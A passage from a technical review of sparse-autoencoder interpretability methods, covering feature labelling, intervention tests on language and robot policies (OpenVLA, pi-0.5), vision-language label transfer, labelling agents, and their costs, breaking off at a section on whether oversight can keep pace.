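Many agents act by writing messages and commands, so their trajectories are already text, but their length makes them difficult to read. Yan, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Data-Centric Interpretability for LLM-based Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, trained a language model to play Diplomacy, a board game in which seven players negotiate and form and break alliances. One game is about 50,000 tokens long and would take a person more than two and a half hours to read. Two training runs produced 6,400 games.

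Yan and colleagues ran the text of their trained model's games through a different model, Gemma 3, rather than examining the trained model's internals. They tagged the text using a published Gemma Scope 2 dictionary of 262,000 features. They cut each game into overlapping pieces of 1,024 tokens, recorded up to 100 active features per token, and kept only the activity on the agent's own output. This produced 6 billion feature values. They then looked for features that became more or less active as training went on, and labelled only the strongest candidates.

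Searching for candidate features first and labelling them afterwards saves a lot of money. At the Gemini 4 Neon prices used earlier, labelling 200 candidates, using five full-length pieces for each, costs about $3.40 in total. The training that produced the games cost about $30,000.

Single features were often too narrow to be useful, so Yan and colleagues had a language model discard the uninteresting ones and group the rest by behaviour. For comparison, they also had language models summarise the games and propose changes directly. Three developers of the game environment rated the resulting hypotheses. In a separate test, a language model, with and without the hypothesis, judged which of two excerpts came from later in training.

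| Source of the hypothesis | Rated helpful | Rated interpretable | Significantly helped the judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Groups of features | 0.85 | 0.83 | 26 of 29 |
| Single features | 0.63 | 0.72 | 9 of 20 |
| Summaries by language models | 0.90 | 0.86 | 3 of 14 |

The summaries helped the judge least, although the developers liked them best. One of the most useful groups covered the agent's habit of correcting itself mid-thought, and another covered its habit of posing as Napoleon with royal titles. A further study with human users found that hypotheses that seem interesting can make people worse at understanding the agent. Ratings based only on reading a label are therefore a poor substitute for testing what the label predicts.

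The tags describe how another model represents the agent's text, not the agent's own computation, so they can't reveal a plan that leaves no trace in the text. But because the labels belong to the reading model, researchers can reuse them for any agent that writes, including agents whose weights they can't access.

An agent that operates a computer from screenshots would fall between these cases. Its clicks and keystrokes leave a written log, and the software can record which window is open and which button the agent pressed, so a rule like MIND's would have many automatically recorded facts to use. The screenshots would still need image features, or a model that first turns each screen into text.

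## Testing what a feature does

A label can correctly describe when a feature is active and still be wrong about what the feature does. Suppose a feature in a robot policy is active whenever the gripper closes on a cup. The feature might make the gripper close, it might only register that the gripper has closed, or later layers might not use it. The recorded activity could look the same in all three cases, so researchers have to change the feature while the model runs to tell them apart. When Ahmed and colleagues did this to a pi-0.5 feature named for movement in one direction, the arm moved that way less often.

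### An altered pass in text

Paulo and colleagues automated both labelling a feature's effects in a language model and testing the label. They call the test intervention scoring. To write the label, they take ten prompts and cut each one off at the first token that activates the feature. They strengthen the feature at that token, run the model, and list the next tokens whose probability rose most. In an example they give to the explainer, labelled "numbers", strengthening the feature raises the probability of "4" by 0.11 after the prompt "Given 4x is less than 10," and the probability of "one" by 0.14 after "For some reason".

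To test the label, they have the model continue 30 other prompts by up to eight tokens, once with the edit and once without. A scorer reads each continuation and estimates how probable the label is. The score is

S = average of log p(label | altered text) − average of log p(label | ordinary text)

If the scorer always gives "numbers" a probability of 0.10 after the altered text and 0.02 after the ordinary text, S is log 5, or about 1.6. A score of zero means that the edit did not make the label more likely.

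A strong enough edit can make a model produce the same word whatever the prompt, and that effect is very easy to label. Paulo and colleagues therefore adjust the strength of each edit until it shifts the model's next-token probabilities by a set amount, and compare features only when the shifts are the same size. As a check, they also scored a dictionary with random weights and a set of shuffled labels. Both did worse than the real features with their own labels.

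The test needs at most 30 × 2 × 8 = 480 generated tokens per feature, not counting the search for the right steering strength. Steering image or audio features is similarly easy when the model answers in text.

### Why a robot needs whole rollouts

A robot policy's next action is much harder to interpret. If an edit moves the arm two millimetres to the left, the robot may be heading for a different object, taking a wider path to the same one, or showing ordinary variation. Jin and colleagues point out that a robot produces a meaningful outcome only after many correct steps. Each step also changes what the cameras see, so the effects of an edit can grow or fade. They therefore use closed-loop tests, in which the altered policy keeps acting until it finishes the task or runs out of time.

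The OpenVLA test uses 50 rollouts for every feature and strength, five on each of a suite's ten tasks. If each rollout lasts 200 steps, the model would generate 70,000 action tokens over the 50 rollouts, nearly 150 times as many tokens as in the text test, and process a new camera image at every step.

Even 50 rollouts give only a rough estimate of a policy's success rate. If the policy succeeds 68 per cent of the time, chance alone can move the measured rate by about 13 percentage points either way. Reducing this margin to five points would take more than 300 rollouts.

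A quicker test works when the robot's first movement is enough to answer the question. In *Multi-Dimensional Featurizers Yield Fine-Grained Steering and Data Shaping in Robot Foundation Models*, two objects sit at opposite ends of a table, and the policy is instructed to pick up one of them. The researchers edit a few features and check whether the first planned movement now heads for the other object. They compared the result with the effect of replacing the full activations at the same place. Editing one standard SAE feature at the position from which the policy reads out its action reproduced 98 per cent of that effect. At an earlier layer, editing an average of 3.5 features at the token for the object's name reproduced 82 per cent. This test shows which object the robot would head for, but not whether it would grasp it.

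### Choosing features by events

Jin and colleagues reduce the number of rollouts by testing only the features most likely to matter. They select them in four steps:

1. Find the key moments in each rollout. An algorithm picks the fewest points on the path of the robot's hand that allow straight lines between them to stay close to the real path. The points tend to fall where the hand changes direction or speed, and a rollout has about four to seven of them.
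2. Group similar moments from the same task into events, using the camera images, the position of the hand, the state of the gripper and the time elapsed. Position alone would confuse a grasp with a release that happens nearby.
3. Discard events that occur in fewer than half of a task's rollouts. This leaves 35 to 61 events per suite.
4. Rank every alive feature by how much its activity changes around the remaining events.

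For the ranking, they compare the feature's activity with three templates: a brief pulse, a step up and a step down. The score for one template at one moment is

s = max(0, Σ q(δ) × z(t + δ))

where t is the time of the event, δ counts the steps before and after it, z is the feature's value, and q is the template. Each template sums to zero, so a feature with constant activity scores zero however strong it is. Jin and colleagues look five steps to each side. The table uses only two steps to each side, with invented values:

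| Feature values around the event | Average | Pulse | Step up | Step down |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0, 1, 1, 1 | 0.6 | 0.36 | 1.10 | 0 |
| 0, 0, 1, 0, 0 | 0.2 | 0.72 | 0.37 | 0 |
| 5, 5, 5, 5, 5 | 5.0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The event ranking puts the constant feature last, although it would come first in a ranking by average activity. The feature that switches on at the event and stays on ranks high. Scores are averaged over all the events in a suite, so a feature that changes at many events ranks highest.

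No step requires a label. For OpenVLA, Jin and colleagues had Gemini 3.1 Pro name the events from the images, but the ranking doesn't use the names. The method's main limitation is that it detects events only from the hand's movement, so it misses an object slipping if the slip doesn't change the hand's path.

### Switching off the top features

Jin and colleagues then set the highest-ranked features to zero, one at a time, for whole rollouts. They tested the top five features for OpenVLA and the top three for each layer of pi-0.5. For comparison, they did the same with the features that were most active on average and with randomly chosen alive features. The table gives the average success rates across the four LIBERO suites, with ranges where they tested several layers.

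| Part of the policy | Unaltered | Event-ranked | Most active | Random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA, last layer | 68.0% | 48.8% | 63.5% | 68.7% |
| pi-0.5 backbone, four layers | 97% | 94–96% | 94–97% | 96% |
| pi-0.5 action expert, four layers | 96% | 0–15% | 0–0.2% | 73–96% |

On OpenVLA, success fell by 19.2 points for the event-ranked features and rose by 0.7 points for the random ones, which is small enough to be chance. Success fell by only 4.5 points for the most active features, so changing at the right moment was a better sign of a feature's importance than being strongly active. Three of the five event-ranked features accounted for nearly all of the 19.2-point drop.

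In pi-0.5, switching off one feature in the vision-language backbone made almost no difference, while switching off one top-ranked feature in the action expert usually stopped the robot from completing any task. Jin and colleagues think this is because the backbone affects movement only indirectly, whereas the action expert computes it. In the action expert, switching off the most active features harmed performance at least as much as switching off those chosen by the event ranking, so the evidence for the event ranking comes from one layer of OpenVLA.

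The backbone's features still matter in combination. When Jin and colleagues switched off 16 random features at once in its first layer, success on the LIBERO-Goal suite fell from 98 to 8 per cent. Grant and colleagues also found that removing a single feature had no effect in 28 to 92 per cent of the combinations of concept and task they tried, depending on the policy. A feature's label may therefore be correct even if removing it has no effect, because other features can carry the same information.

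### How specific the effects are

If suppressing a feature lowers a policy's success rate, the policy depends on that feature, but the drop alone doesn't show what the feature does. Suppressing a feature that handles one event should mainly harm tasks that contain that event. Jin and colleagues tested this by suppressing the top feature for each of 30 events, both in the task the event came from and in a different task. On OpenVLA, success fell by 17.8 points in the original task and 17.3 in the other. In the action expert of pi-0.5, it fell by 24.0 points in the original task and 26.9 in the other. These features probably serve general skills such as reaching and grasping, so naming them after one task's event would be too narrow.

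The damage may not depend much on the dictionary either. In another experiment, Jin and colleagues reduced one SAE feature to 60 per cent of its value, then made changes of the same size in directions that did not come from an SAE. In the action expert, reducing the feature lowered success from 99 to 77 per cent. Changing the activations along a principal component, a direction along which they vary a lot, lowered it to 79.5 per cent, and changing them along a random direction lowered it to 89 per cent. None of these edits had a detectable effect on OpenVLA. The 19.2-point drop came from removing features completely, and this experiment did not test whether removing other directions completely would cause a similar drop.

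The effect of turning off a feature also depends on when it is turned off. Jin and colleagues tested the action expert on 12 tasks, using only starting positions from which the unaltered policy succeeded. The policy succeeded 17 per cent of the time with a top-ranked feature off throughout, and 71 per cent of the time with the feature off for only the last 30 steps before the task would normally end. Much of the drop in success may therefore come from errors that build up over the rollout and take the robot into situations it rarely meets.

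Success rates can also miss an effect. When Jin and colleagues raised certain features in the action expert to 1.5 times their normal value, the robot lifted a bowl 6 to 7 centimetres higher and still completed every trial. One of these features came from the random sample, so the rankings had missed a feature with a clear effect on movement. When they amplified another lift-related feature while giving the robot an unrelated instruction, it lifted the bowl no higher than usual. The feature seems to adjust a lift that is already under way, so "lifts the bowl" would be a misleading label.

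### What it would cost to test everything

About 2,600 of the 32,768 features in OpenVLA's last layer (8 per cent) are alive. Testing each of them with 50 rollouts would take about 130,000 rollouts for one layer, one suite and one strength.

On the real arm that Jin and colleagues used, a rollout lasts up to ten seconds, and the arm takes another five to move into position. At 15 seconds each, 130,000 rollouts would take about 540 hours, or 68 eight-hour days. This is only illustrative, because the OpenVLA tests ran in simulation and the timings come from pi-0.5 doing a simpler task. If a person also needs 30 seconds to put the objects back after each rollout, the total rises to about 1,600 hours, and the labour costs about $32,500 at $20 an hour.

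Simulation is much cheaper. Grant and colleagues used about 10,000 GPU-hours for a study with over 420,000 rollouts. That total includes training their dictionaries, so each rollout took at most 86 seconds of GPU time. At that rate, 130,000 rollouts need about 3,100 GPU-hours. If a GPU costs $2 an hour, that is about $6,200, or $2.40 per feature. In one of the text studies described earlier, labeling and scoring a feature cost nine cents, so testing one in closed-loop simulation costs about 26 times as much.

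The total number of rollouts depends heavily on how many features are alive. The sixth layer of pi-0.5's action expert has only about 150 live features, and testing them would take 7,500 rollouts. In a layer of the backbone, nearly all 2,048 features are alive, and testing them would take about 100,000 rollouts.

Ranking the features first avoids most of this work. The OpenVLA comparison used 4,000 rollouts to cover four rankings on all four suites, less than 1 per cent of the 520,000 that a complete test would need. But a ranking can leave out features that matter, such as the bowl-lifting feature from the random sample.

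### Why good reconstruction is not enough

Before testing individual features, researchers need to know whether the dictionary preserves the information the policy uses. To check this, Jin and colleagues replaced a layer's activations with the dictionary's reconstructions and let the robot act. The table counts layers from zero.

| Policy and layer | Variance explained | Success, unaltered | Success on reconstructions |
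|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA, layer 0 | 91.1% | 68.0% | 0.0% |
| OpenVLA, layer 16 | 99.9% | 68.0% | 0.0% |
| OpenVLA, layer 24 | 99.8% | 68.0% | 0.2% |
| OpenVLA, layer 31 | 99.5% | 68.0% | 34.8% |
| pi-0.5 backbone, layer 11 | 96.3% | 96.8% | 97.8% |
| pi-0.5 action expert, layer 17 | 95.9% | 96.4% | 97.2% |

The middle-layer OpenVLA dictionaries explain more of the variance than those for pi-0.5, yet the robot almost never succeeds with them. A small reconstruction error can make OpenVLA choose the wrong movement, and its failures tend to persist. The policy outputs a movement close to zero, so the arm stays where it is and the camera image stays the same. With no new information, the policy repeats the near-zero movement until time runs out.

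Even rare errors can ruin a long task. If a robot makes an error it can't recover from on one step in 100, only 13 per cent of its 200-step rollouts will succeed. A text model that picks one wrong word can often still produce a readable sentence.

Variance explained treats an error in any direction as equally serious, but the policy may depend on some directions far more than others. *Multi-Dimensional Featurizers* instead measures how much an error changes the probability of the policy's own actions. For a small error e, the change in log-probability is approximately

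e · g = e₁g₁ + e₂g₂ + …

where g records how sensitive the log-probability is to each number in the activation. Suppose that g is (0, 10). An error of (0.1, 0) then has no effect, while an error of (0, 0.1) changes the log-probability by 1, although both count the same towards the variance. Dictionaries trained with this measure explained less of the variance but preserved the probabilities of actions better. The measure needs no rollouts, but it can't show how errors build up once the robot moves.

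Jin and colleagues could still test features in OpenVLA because their edits keep the part of each activation that the dictionary misses. They used the last layer, where the reconstructions did the least harm. At layer 16, the policy depends on something in the 0.1 per cent of the variance that the dictionary misses, so labelling every feature in the dictionary would not reveal it.

### Separating an object from its usual place

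A feature can have a strong, repeatable effect and still be hard to label. For example, a feature that seems to stand for reaching for an object may stand for reaching for the object's usual place. Switching the feature off would make the robot miss both, and strengthening it would send the robot towards both, so Grant and colleagues argue that tests of single features can't distinguish the two interpretations.

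In their experiment with activations recorded during another task, they replaced far more of the computation at once. They overwrote the last two layers of pi-0.5's action expert with these activations in 1,968 episodes. The robot followed the recorded path 99.6 per cent of the time and completed the task it had been given only 2.6 per cent of the time. When they inserted random vectors of the same size instead, the movements resembled the recorded task no more often than chance, so the effect depends on what the activations contain.

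The 99.6 per cent figure is less surprising than it sounds, because the experiment overwrote those two layers at every position in the planned movement, leaving no later layer that could take the new scene into account. Grant and colleagues report that the output matches the recorded action exactly if the random noise from which pi-0.5 builds each movement is also the same. The result shows that the last layers hold a movement the policy has already computed, but it gives little evidence of how earlier layers determined the destination.

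The moved-object test on the real arm supports this reading. The arm went to the object's old position only when the activations were inserted. Without them, the same policy reached for the object in its new place, so it can use visual input. However, separate evidence suggests that the policy relies too much on familiar positions. Grant and colleagues cite a benchmark on which moving the objects lowered pi-0.5's success rate from 92–98 per cent to 8–38 per cent.

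The effect also varies between policies. The movement followed the inserted activations in 57.0 per cent of cases on GR00T N1.5 and 52.1 per cent on SmolVLA. The figure for X-VLA was 99.8 per cent excluding steps where the movement resembled both tasks about equally, but 39.5 per cent including them. For pi-0.5, it was 99.6 per cent either way.

A single-feature test could show whether the feature is tied to the object or to its location if researchers also moved the object and repeated the test. This would double the number of rollouts, and it would work only if the unaltered policy still succeeds in the new layout.

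### Safety limits on real robots

Too strong an edit makes a language model produce nonsense, but it may make a robot arm swing into something. In simulation, Jin and colleagues found that when they edited the action expert, success fell from normal to almost zero over a narrow range of edit strengths, so a small miscalibration can make the arm unstable. They therefore limited the strengths they used on hardware to protect the robot and the people nearby, but they have not established which strengths are safe. Weaker edits tend to have smaller effects, and detecting an effect half as large takes about four times as many rollouts.

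In their hardware task, the arm had to approach either red or yellow chips, as instructed. Suppressing selected features in the last layer of the action expert left the arm farther from the requested chips, while doing so in earlier layers gave noisier results. They could not reliably make the arm choose a particular colour. They also tried the method of Häon, Stocking and colleagues, which finds directions linked to words, in this case words for red and yellow. Over ten rollouts per condition, its effects overlapped with those of random directions, and naming the colour in the instruction worked better.

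## Ways to make labels cheaper

Most methods for making labels cheaper reduce either ℓ, the cost of writing a label, or the cost of finding examples. They leave t unchanged because an intervention test still needs new runs of the model. Each method also replaces the work it removes with an assumption, and the label is wrong where that assumption fails.

### Reusing labels from text

Many vision-language models consist of a vision encoder, a language model and a projector, a small network that turns the encoder's output into vectors the language model can process. If the language model already has a labelled dictionary, the same labels might describe pictures. Kravets, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretability Transfer from Language to Vision via Sparse Autoencoders*, present a method called VISTA that trains the projector with this in mind. The encoder and the language model stay frozen,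 so the text dictionary remains valid. Training minimises

total loss = L_text + (1/|M|) × Σ ‖SAE_l(v_l) − v_l‖²

L_text is the usual loss for predicting the right words about an image. In the added second term, v_l is the activation of an image token at layer l of the language model, SAE_l(v_l) is the text dictionary's reconstruction of that activation, and M is the set of layers in the sum. Kravets and colleagues used the first five layers.

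The hexagon from the first section can serve as an example of a text dictionary. An image vector of (0.9, 0.1) lies close to direction 1 and adds 0.01 to the loss. A vector of (0.75, 0.43) lies midway between directions 1 and 2 and adds 0.18, so training pushes it towards a labelled direction. This helps if the picture shows something that text features cover. But if the vector represents a visual property with no text feature, training tends to erase the property or give it the wrong label.

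The alternative is to adapt the text dictionary to images and label it again, which Kravets and colleagues estimate would take about half a million requests to a language model for Gemma 2 2B alone. At the Gemini 4 Neon prices used earlier, that many labels would cost about $1,050 from text passages or $9,250 from default images. Training the projector takes 200 to 290 GPU-hours, or $400 to $580 at $2 an hour, and a new model of this type needs a projector anyway. Skipping detection tests would save more, since testing half a million image labels would cost about $188,000. But researchers can skip those tests only if a label that predicts a feature's activity on text also predicts it on images.

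To check the labels, Kravets and colleagues took the three most active features for each image at each layer and asked a model whether any of their three labels described something in the image. With the image encoder DINOv2 and Gemma 2 2B, the added loss roughly tripled the share of images with a matching label, to 63 per cent on familiar kinds of image and 58 per cent on a set that included sketches, paintings and clip art. The test is lenient, because one matching label in three is enough and a label as broad as "terms and concepts related to birds" fits any picture of a bird.

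A second test covered labels that named a visible object. The researchers checked whether the image token with the strongest activation lay inside the box that annotators had drawn around that object. With Gemma 2 2B, the score was 0.927 for DINOv2, 0.702 for I-JEPA, which learns by predicting hidden parts of images, and 0.201 for CLIP, which learns to match whole images with captions. With CLIP, the patch with the strongest activation for "cat" would therefore usually show something else. CLIP's score rose to 0.642 with the larger Gemma 2 9B, so the result also depends on the language model.

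The best evidence for the labels comes from editing. In 100 photographs, Kravets and colleagues subtracted the text direction for an object from the patches that showed it, or added the direction for a different object. A model graded the new description from 0 to 2, giving a 2 if the object had disappeared or changed and the description invented nothing else. With DINOv2, the average scores were 1.43 for removal and 1.46 for replacement. Without the added loss in training, the same edits averaged 0.22 and 0.06.

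VISTA explains a model that its developers have altered to make it explainable. Its labels may not apply to a model already in use, and the alteration could make the new model worse. The benchmark results are mixed. In the table, GQA tests answers to questions about the contents of images, POPE tests whether the model reports objects that aren't there, and LLaVA-Bench tests open-ended answers. Each cell gives the score without the added loss, then with it.

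| Language model and encoder | GQA | POPE (F1) | LLaVA-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B, DINOv2 | 43.5 → 42.1 | 72.5 → 74.9 | 39.2 → 41.1 |
| Gemma 2 9B, DINOv2 | 47.4 → 47.3 | 83.0 → 82.0 | 41.0 → 44.2 |
| Gemma 2 9B, CLIP | 49.6 → 44.2 | 82.5 → 77.0 | 43.9 → 42.7 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, DINOv2 | 41.0 → 51.6 | 78.5 → 83.3 | 36.6 → 42.6 |

With DINOv2 the harm is small on these three tests, although both Gemma models also scored 6 to 7 per cent lower on the perception part of a fourth benchmark, MME. Llama improved on every test, but it started below the much smaller Gemma 2 2B on GQA, so part of its gain may come from the added training loss correcting a poorly trained projector. Of the encoders in the table, CLIP has the largest drop in scores and also the worst localisation.

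VISTA can name only what the text dictionary covers. Kravets and colleagues acknowledge that a rare visual concept may activate a broader, less precise feature. The method also inherits any errors in the text labels. When Parkhamchuk and Payne checked one text dictionary's labels by hand, they rejected 38 per cent.

Some of the translation into words may happen without special training. *Using OCR Heads to Verbalize Image Semantics* (2026) finds that the parts of four vision-language models that read writing in pictures also pick up the meaning of image tokens that contain no writing. When the researchers edited only the directions that these parts read, Qwen3-VL-2B described an ant as an iPod. Text labels might therefore apply to some of what an unaltered model represents. This doesn't show that a text dictionary can rebuild the whole image token. Without VISTA's added loss, image tokens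 fitted the dictionaries badly in the early layers of the Gemma models and in every layer of Llama.

### Naming features from a word list

A network that represents pictures and words with the same features needs no explainer, because the words that activate a feature can serve as its label. *Sparse CLIP* builds such a network by training CLIP with a final layer widened from 768 numbers to 55,296 and with negative values set to zero. Fewer than 1 per cent of the features are then active on a typical input, without a separate SAE.

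Naming the features took 98,619 short passes through the text half of the network, one for each word on the list. Each pass gives a word's value on all 55,296 features, so the number of passes doesn't depend on the number of features. Having an explainer label the same features from five default images each would cost about $1,020.

That saving is tiny compared with the cost of training the network from scratch on 2.2 billion pairs of images and captions, so the method makes sense only for developers who are going to train an image encoder anyway. They give up little accuracy. One sparse version averaged 75.6 per cent on six image-classification tests, against 75.1 for an ordinary CLIP trained for comparison, but it was worse at retrieval, ranking the right caption first for 59.9 per cent of images instead of 62.7. The wider layer adds 14 per cent to the size of the vision half, and *Sparse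 CLIP* leaves open whether the extra parameters explain the gains.

The new assumption is that a feature means the same thing for words as for pictures. The researchers found that the strongest words and images agree for most features, but they give no score for the labels. In one of their examples, a feature for Britishness is active on pictures of currency, buildings and food, but its strongest words are mostly names of cities, so someone who read only the words would probably label it "British cities". Single words are also a poor fit for events and relations, such as a hand about to close on a cup.

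Naming features from a word list costs almost nothing, so researchers can rename every feature at each stage of training. This helps because features can change. One feature's strongest word went from "goatee" to "Ryan Gosling" and then to "David Beckham".

### Describing a feature from its direction

A feature's direction is a vector of the kind a language model already processes, so the model might be able to put it into words without seeing any examples. Meng, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *SAEVerbalizer*, trained Gemma 3 models to do this. They give the model a fixed prompt that ends by asking for the target concept, and add the direction to the activations of the prompt's last four tokens at one layer:

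h′ = h + α × n × v / ‖v‖

Here h is the activation at one of those tokens, v is the feature's direction, n is the average length of the activations there, and α, normally 0.2, sets the strength. The researchers then train the later layers to output the feature's known label. The labels come from Neuronpedia, a website that publishes features with automatic labels. A language model filters out the poor ones before training.

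The table shows how often the largest, 27-billion-parameter model agreed with Neuronpedia on features that were not in its training data. The early features are those at the start of the dictionary, which the dictionary's training prioritizes.

| Labels used in training | Filtered features | Strictly filtered features | Strictly filtered early features |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.6% | 1.2% | 2.5% |
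| 1,500 | 36.4% | 41.3% | 74.0% |
| 12,000 | 48.1% | 49.2% | 80.5% |
| 48,000 | 52.3% | 56.1% | 80.5% |

A few thousand labels are enough to teach the model most of the skill. Writing 48,000 costs about $100 at the text prices used earlier, before filtering. After training, each new label takes one short prompt and at most 15 tokens of output. The same model also labelled a second dictionary for the same layer without further training, with agreement of 57 to 66 per cent. It did worse in later layers, where fewer layers remain to turn the direction into words. At layer 53, agreement was 25 to 52 per cent with 24,000 training labels.

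Agreement is a lenient measure because the judge accepted labels that were broader or narrower than Neuronpedia's, or strongly associated with them. It would therefore overlook many of the faults that matter most. The test also covers only features whose Neuronpedia labels passed the filter. Meng and colleagues checked 200 unfiltered features of another layer by hand and found no coherent pattern in the strongest examples for 155 of them. The Neuronpedia label was wrong for 22 of the other 45, which leaves 23 features, or 11.5 per cent, with both a clear pattern and an accurate label. The trained model will write fluent labels for the rest as well, and the agreement scores don't show whether those labels are accurate.

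*SAEExplainer* (He, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) checks labels against the feature during training. The explainer model proposes several labels for a feature, and a second model writes text to fit each one. The researchers measure how strongly each text activates the feature, then train the explainer to prefer the label that worked best over a plausible one that worked less well. On one layer of Gemma 2 9B, text written from the resulting labels activated the feature 46 per cent of the time, compared with 39 per cent for labels by GPT-5 and 40 per cent for labels by Claude Sonnet 4.5. An explainer built on *Activation Oracles* (2025), which trains models to answer questions about activations in general, scored 20 per cent.

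Training rewarded almost exactly what that test measures, so some advantage was to be expected. But the labels also did better in five of six layers on a test not used in training, which measures how well a label describes the feature's effect on the model's output. This is encouraging because labels written from examples often get this effect wrong.

Both methods produce a label without searching for examples. Scoring the label still requires a probing dataset, which supplies passages where the feature is active and others where it is inactive.

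For images, the closest counterpart is the blank-picture method of Ferrando and colleagues. It needs no training, and by their formula it takes about a fifth of the computation of showing five images. Labels improved as the language model grew from 4 to 12 to 27 billion parameters. The main risk is that the model invents content. Given a blank picture with no feature added, the 27-billion-parameter model described a stylised bird in flight. The labels do depend on the feature, however, since real features scored 0.69 on the generated-image test and random directions scored 0.44, where chance is 0.5. In March 2026, Ferrando and colleagues still listed a trained version for vision-language models as future work.

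*Interpreting Diffusion Model Activations in Natural Language* (Yamamoto, Yoshida and Shimizu, 2026) trained a reader for Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, an image generator that starts from noise and removes it in 28 steps. A language model receives the activations from one step, compressed into 64 tokens, and answers questions about the final picture. At step 6, when the picture is still a blur, it answered more accurately than a larger vision-language model that was shown the blurred picture. But it describes one picture as it is being generated and doesn't label the features of a dictionary. Its training also took 500,000 generated images and 2.5 million question-answer pairs, so much of the cost moves into F.

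Guinot and colleagues in audio and Häon and colleagues in robotics use a simpler method, matching directions to word vectors. Training a reader for robot features would require thousands of reliable feature-label pairs. Some of these might come from naming features with facts that a simulator records.

### Spending more on some features than others

Some features take more evidence to label than others, so using the same prompt for all of them wastes money on the easy ones. Parkhamchuk and Payne sorted text features by token concentration, the share of a feature's total activity that falls on its most common token. If a feature's activity adds up to 100 and 60 of that falls on "forever", its concentration is 0.6. This can be calculated from stored feature values without calling a model. An explainer could label a feature with a concentration of 0.6 from the marked words alone. It needs longer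 passages for a feature with a concentration below 0.1, and for a feature that helps predict the next word, it needs a list of the tokens the feature promotes.

Shortening text prompts saves little, because the cost of the instructions and the answer stays the same. Cutting each of five passages from 32 tokens to 3 lowers the price of a million labels from about $2,100 to $1,700. Lowering image resolution saves more. A million labels cost $18,500 at default resolution and $5,900 at low resolution, so if low resolution were enough for half the features, the total would be $12,200. The features would have to be sorted correctly beforehand, because a feature for a fine texture would lose its detail at low resolution.

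A simpler approach is to try several prompts on each feature and keep the label with the best score. A script that did this beat both Parkhamchuk and Payne's labelling agent and Delphi, the standard pipeline. But using several prompts multiplies the cost of testing. With four prompts per feature, detection tests would cost about $220,000 for a million text features and $1.5 million for a million default-image features. Choosing by score also favours whatever the scorer rewards, and Parkhamchuk and Payne concluded that everything they tried drifted towards gaming the score.

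Labelling agents cost the most per feature. In *SAGE* (2025), one model proposes several labels, a second writes text to test them, a third examines the feature's response, and a fourth decides whether to accept, reject or refine each label. The loop repeats until a label passes. Parkhamchuk and Payne's results don't support reserving such agents for difficult features. The table gives the average of three automatic scores for their agent and for Delphi.

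| Token concentration | Features | Agent | Delphi |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 or more | 5 | 91.6% | 89.5% |
| 0.2 to 0.5 | 12 | 83.1% | 87.2% |
| 0.1 to 0.2 | 5 | 75.6% | 77.6% |
| Below 0.1 | 5 | 74.2% | 76.2% |

The agent was ahead only on the easiest group. The groups are small, and the scores undervalue careful labels, so the agent may be better than it looks. It correctly identified a feature for nouns related to television that Delphi had labelled as the word "on". But it also wasted effort. On one feature it tested four theories and then reworded its label 45 times in pursuit of a 2 per cent gain. It rarely used its tool for steering the model, which could have exposed features that concern the output, because what the tool revealed didn't raise its scores.

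At $0.39 to $1.70 per feature, sending just 1 per cent of a million features to the agent would cost $3,900 to $17,000, more than labelling the whole million once from text. Researchers therefore need a cheap way to choose the 1 per cent. Ferrando and colleagues offer one for images. They labelled each feature twice, once from its strongest images and once by steering a blank picture, and found that the label from images tended to be better when the two labels were similar in meaning. Features whose labels conflict are good candidates for an agent or a human expert. Labels that agree still need testing, because both can contain the same mistake.

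### Scoring features without labels

Another way to save money is to check whether a feature has a recognisable pattern before paying anyone to describe it. *Evaluating SAE interpretability without explanations* (Paulo and Belrose, 2025) does this with an odd-one-out test. The judge sees five short passages, four that activate the feature and one that doesn't, and has to pick the odd one. Random guessing would be right 20 per cent of the time.

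On 56 features from a very small language model, people were right 65 per cent of the time, and 78 per cent when the passages came from the strongest tenth of the feature's activity. About one feature in seven scored below 30 per cent and is probably not worth labelling. The human judges were the researchers themselves, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet's scores had a rank correlation of 0.85 with theirs. Paulo and colleagues found lower correlations, of 0.59 to 0.69, for tests of written labels, but their human raters did a different task from the model.

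The test suits features that people recognise but can't easily put into words, but it can cost more than an ordinary detection test. Paulo and Belrose gave Claude 50 questions per feature. At Gemini 4 Neon's prices, 50 questions with 400 tokens of instructions each cost over 8 cents, compared with 5.5 cents for a detection test. Ten questions would cost less than 2 cents for text and about 18 cents for default images, but the score would be rougher.

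A much cheaper version uses a small model to turn each passage into a vector, then scores a feature by whether the passages that activate it lie close together. Every feature in the dictionary uses the same vectors, so the cost of computing them counts toward F. But this score correlated only 0.48 with human judgment. Paulo and Belrose suspect that the small model captures the general subject of a passage rather than the token that activates the feature.

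*Sparse CLIP* uses a similar score for images, called Clarity, which is the average similarity between pictures that activate the same feature. On the ImageNet photographs, Clarity was 0.559 for one sparse network and 0.519 for an ordinary SAE, compared with a dataset baseline of 0.485. The two cover only 14 and 7 per cent of the distance from that baseline to a perfect score. As with the monosemanticity score, the result depends on the network that measures similarity, in this case the original CLIP. Such scores can help an overseer decide which features to examine first, but an overseer can't use them to determine whether a feature stands for a kitchen knife or a weapon.

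For robots, Jin and colleagues similarly use a ranking by events to select features for expensive tests before anyone has named them. The table shows where researchers have tried each approach. A dash marks a combination that none of the studies named here tested.

| Method | Text | Images | Audio | Video | Robot actions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reusing text labels | Source of the labels | Kravets and colleagues | – | – | – |
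| Matching features to words | – | *Sparse CLIP* | Guinot and colleagues, often unreliable | – | Häon and colleagues, only where the policy has a vocabulary |
| Describing the direction | Meng and colleagues; He and colleagues | Ferrando and colleagues, without training | – | – | – |
| Trying several prompts | Parkhamchuk and Payne | – | – | – | – |
| Labelling agents | *SAGE*; Parkhamchuk and Payne | MAIA, on neurons | – | – | – |
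| Scoring or ranking without labels | Paulo and Belrose | *Sparse CLIP* | Faisal and colleagues, as a filter | Dokme and Vishwanath | Jin and colleagues |

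## Whether oversight can keep pace

Cheaper labels help an overseer more when searching for unknown problems than when watching for known ones. To watch for a known problem, such as a robot dropping cups, an overseer can collect examples of it and then needs only a few well-tested features, or a simple classifier trained directly on the activations. Problems that nobody has thought of provide no examples to collect, so the overseer has to read labels across much of the dictionary and notice an odd one.

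### Known problems and unknown ones

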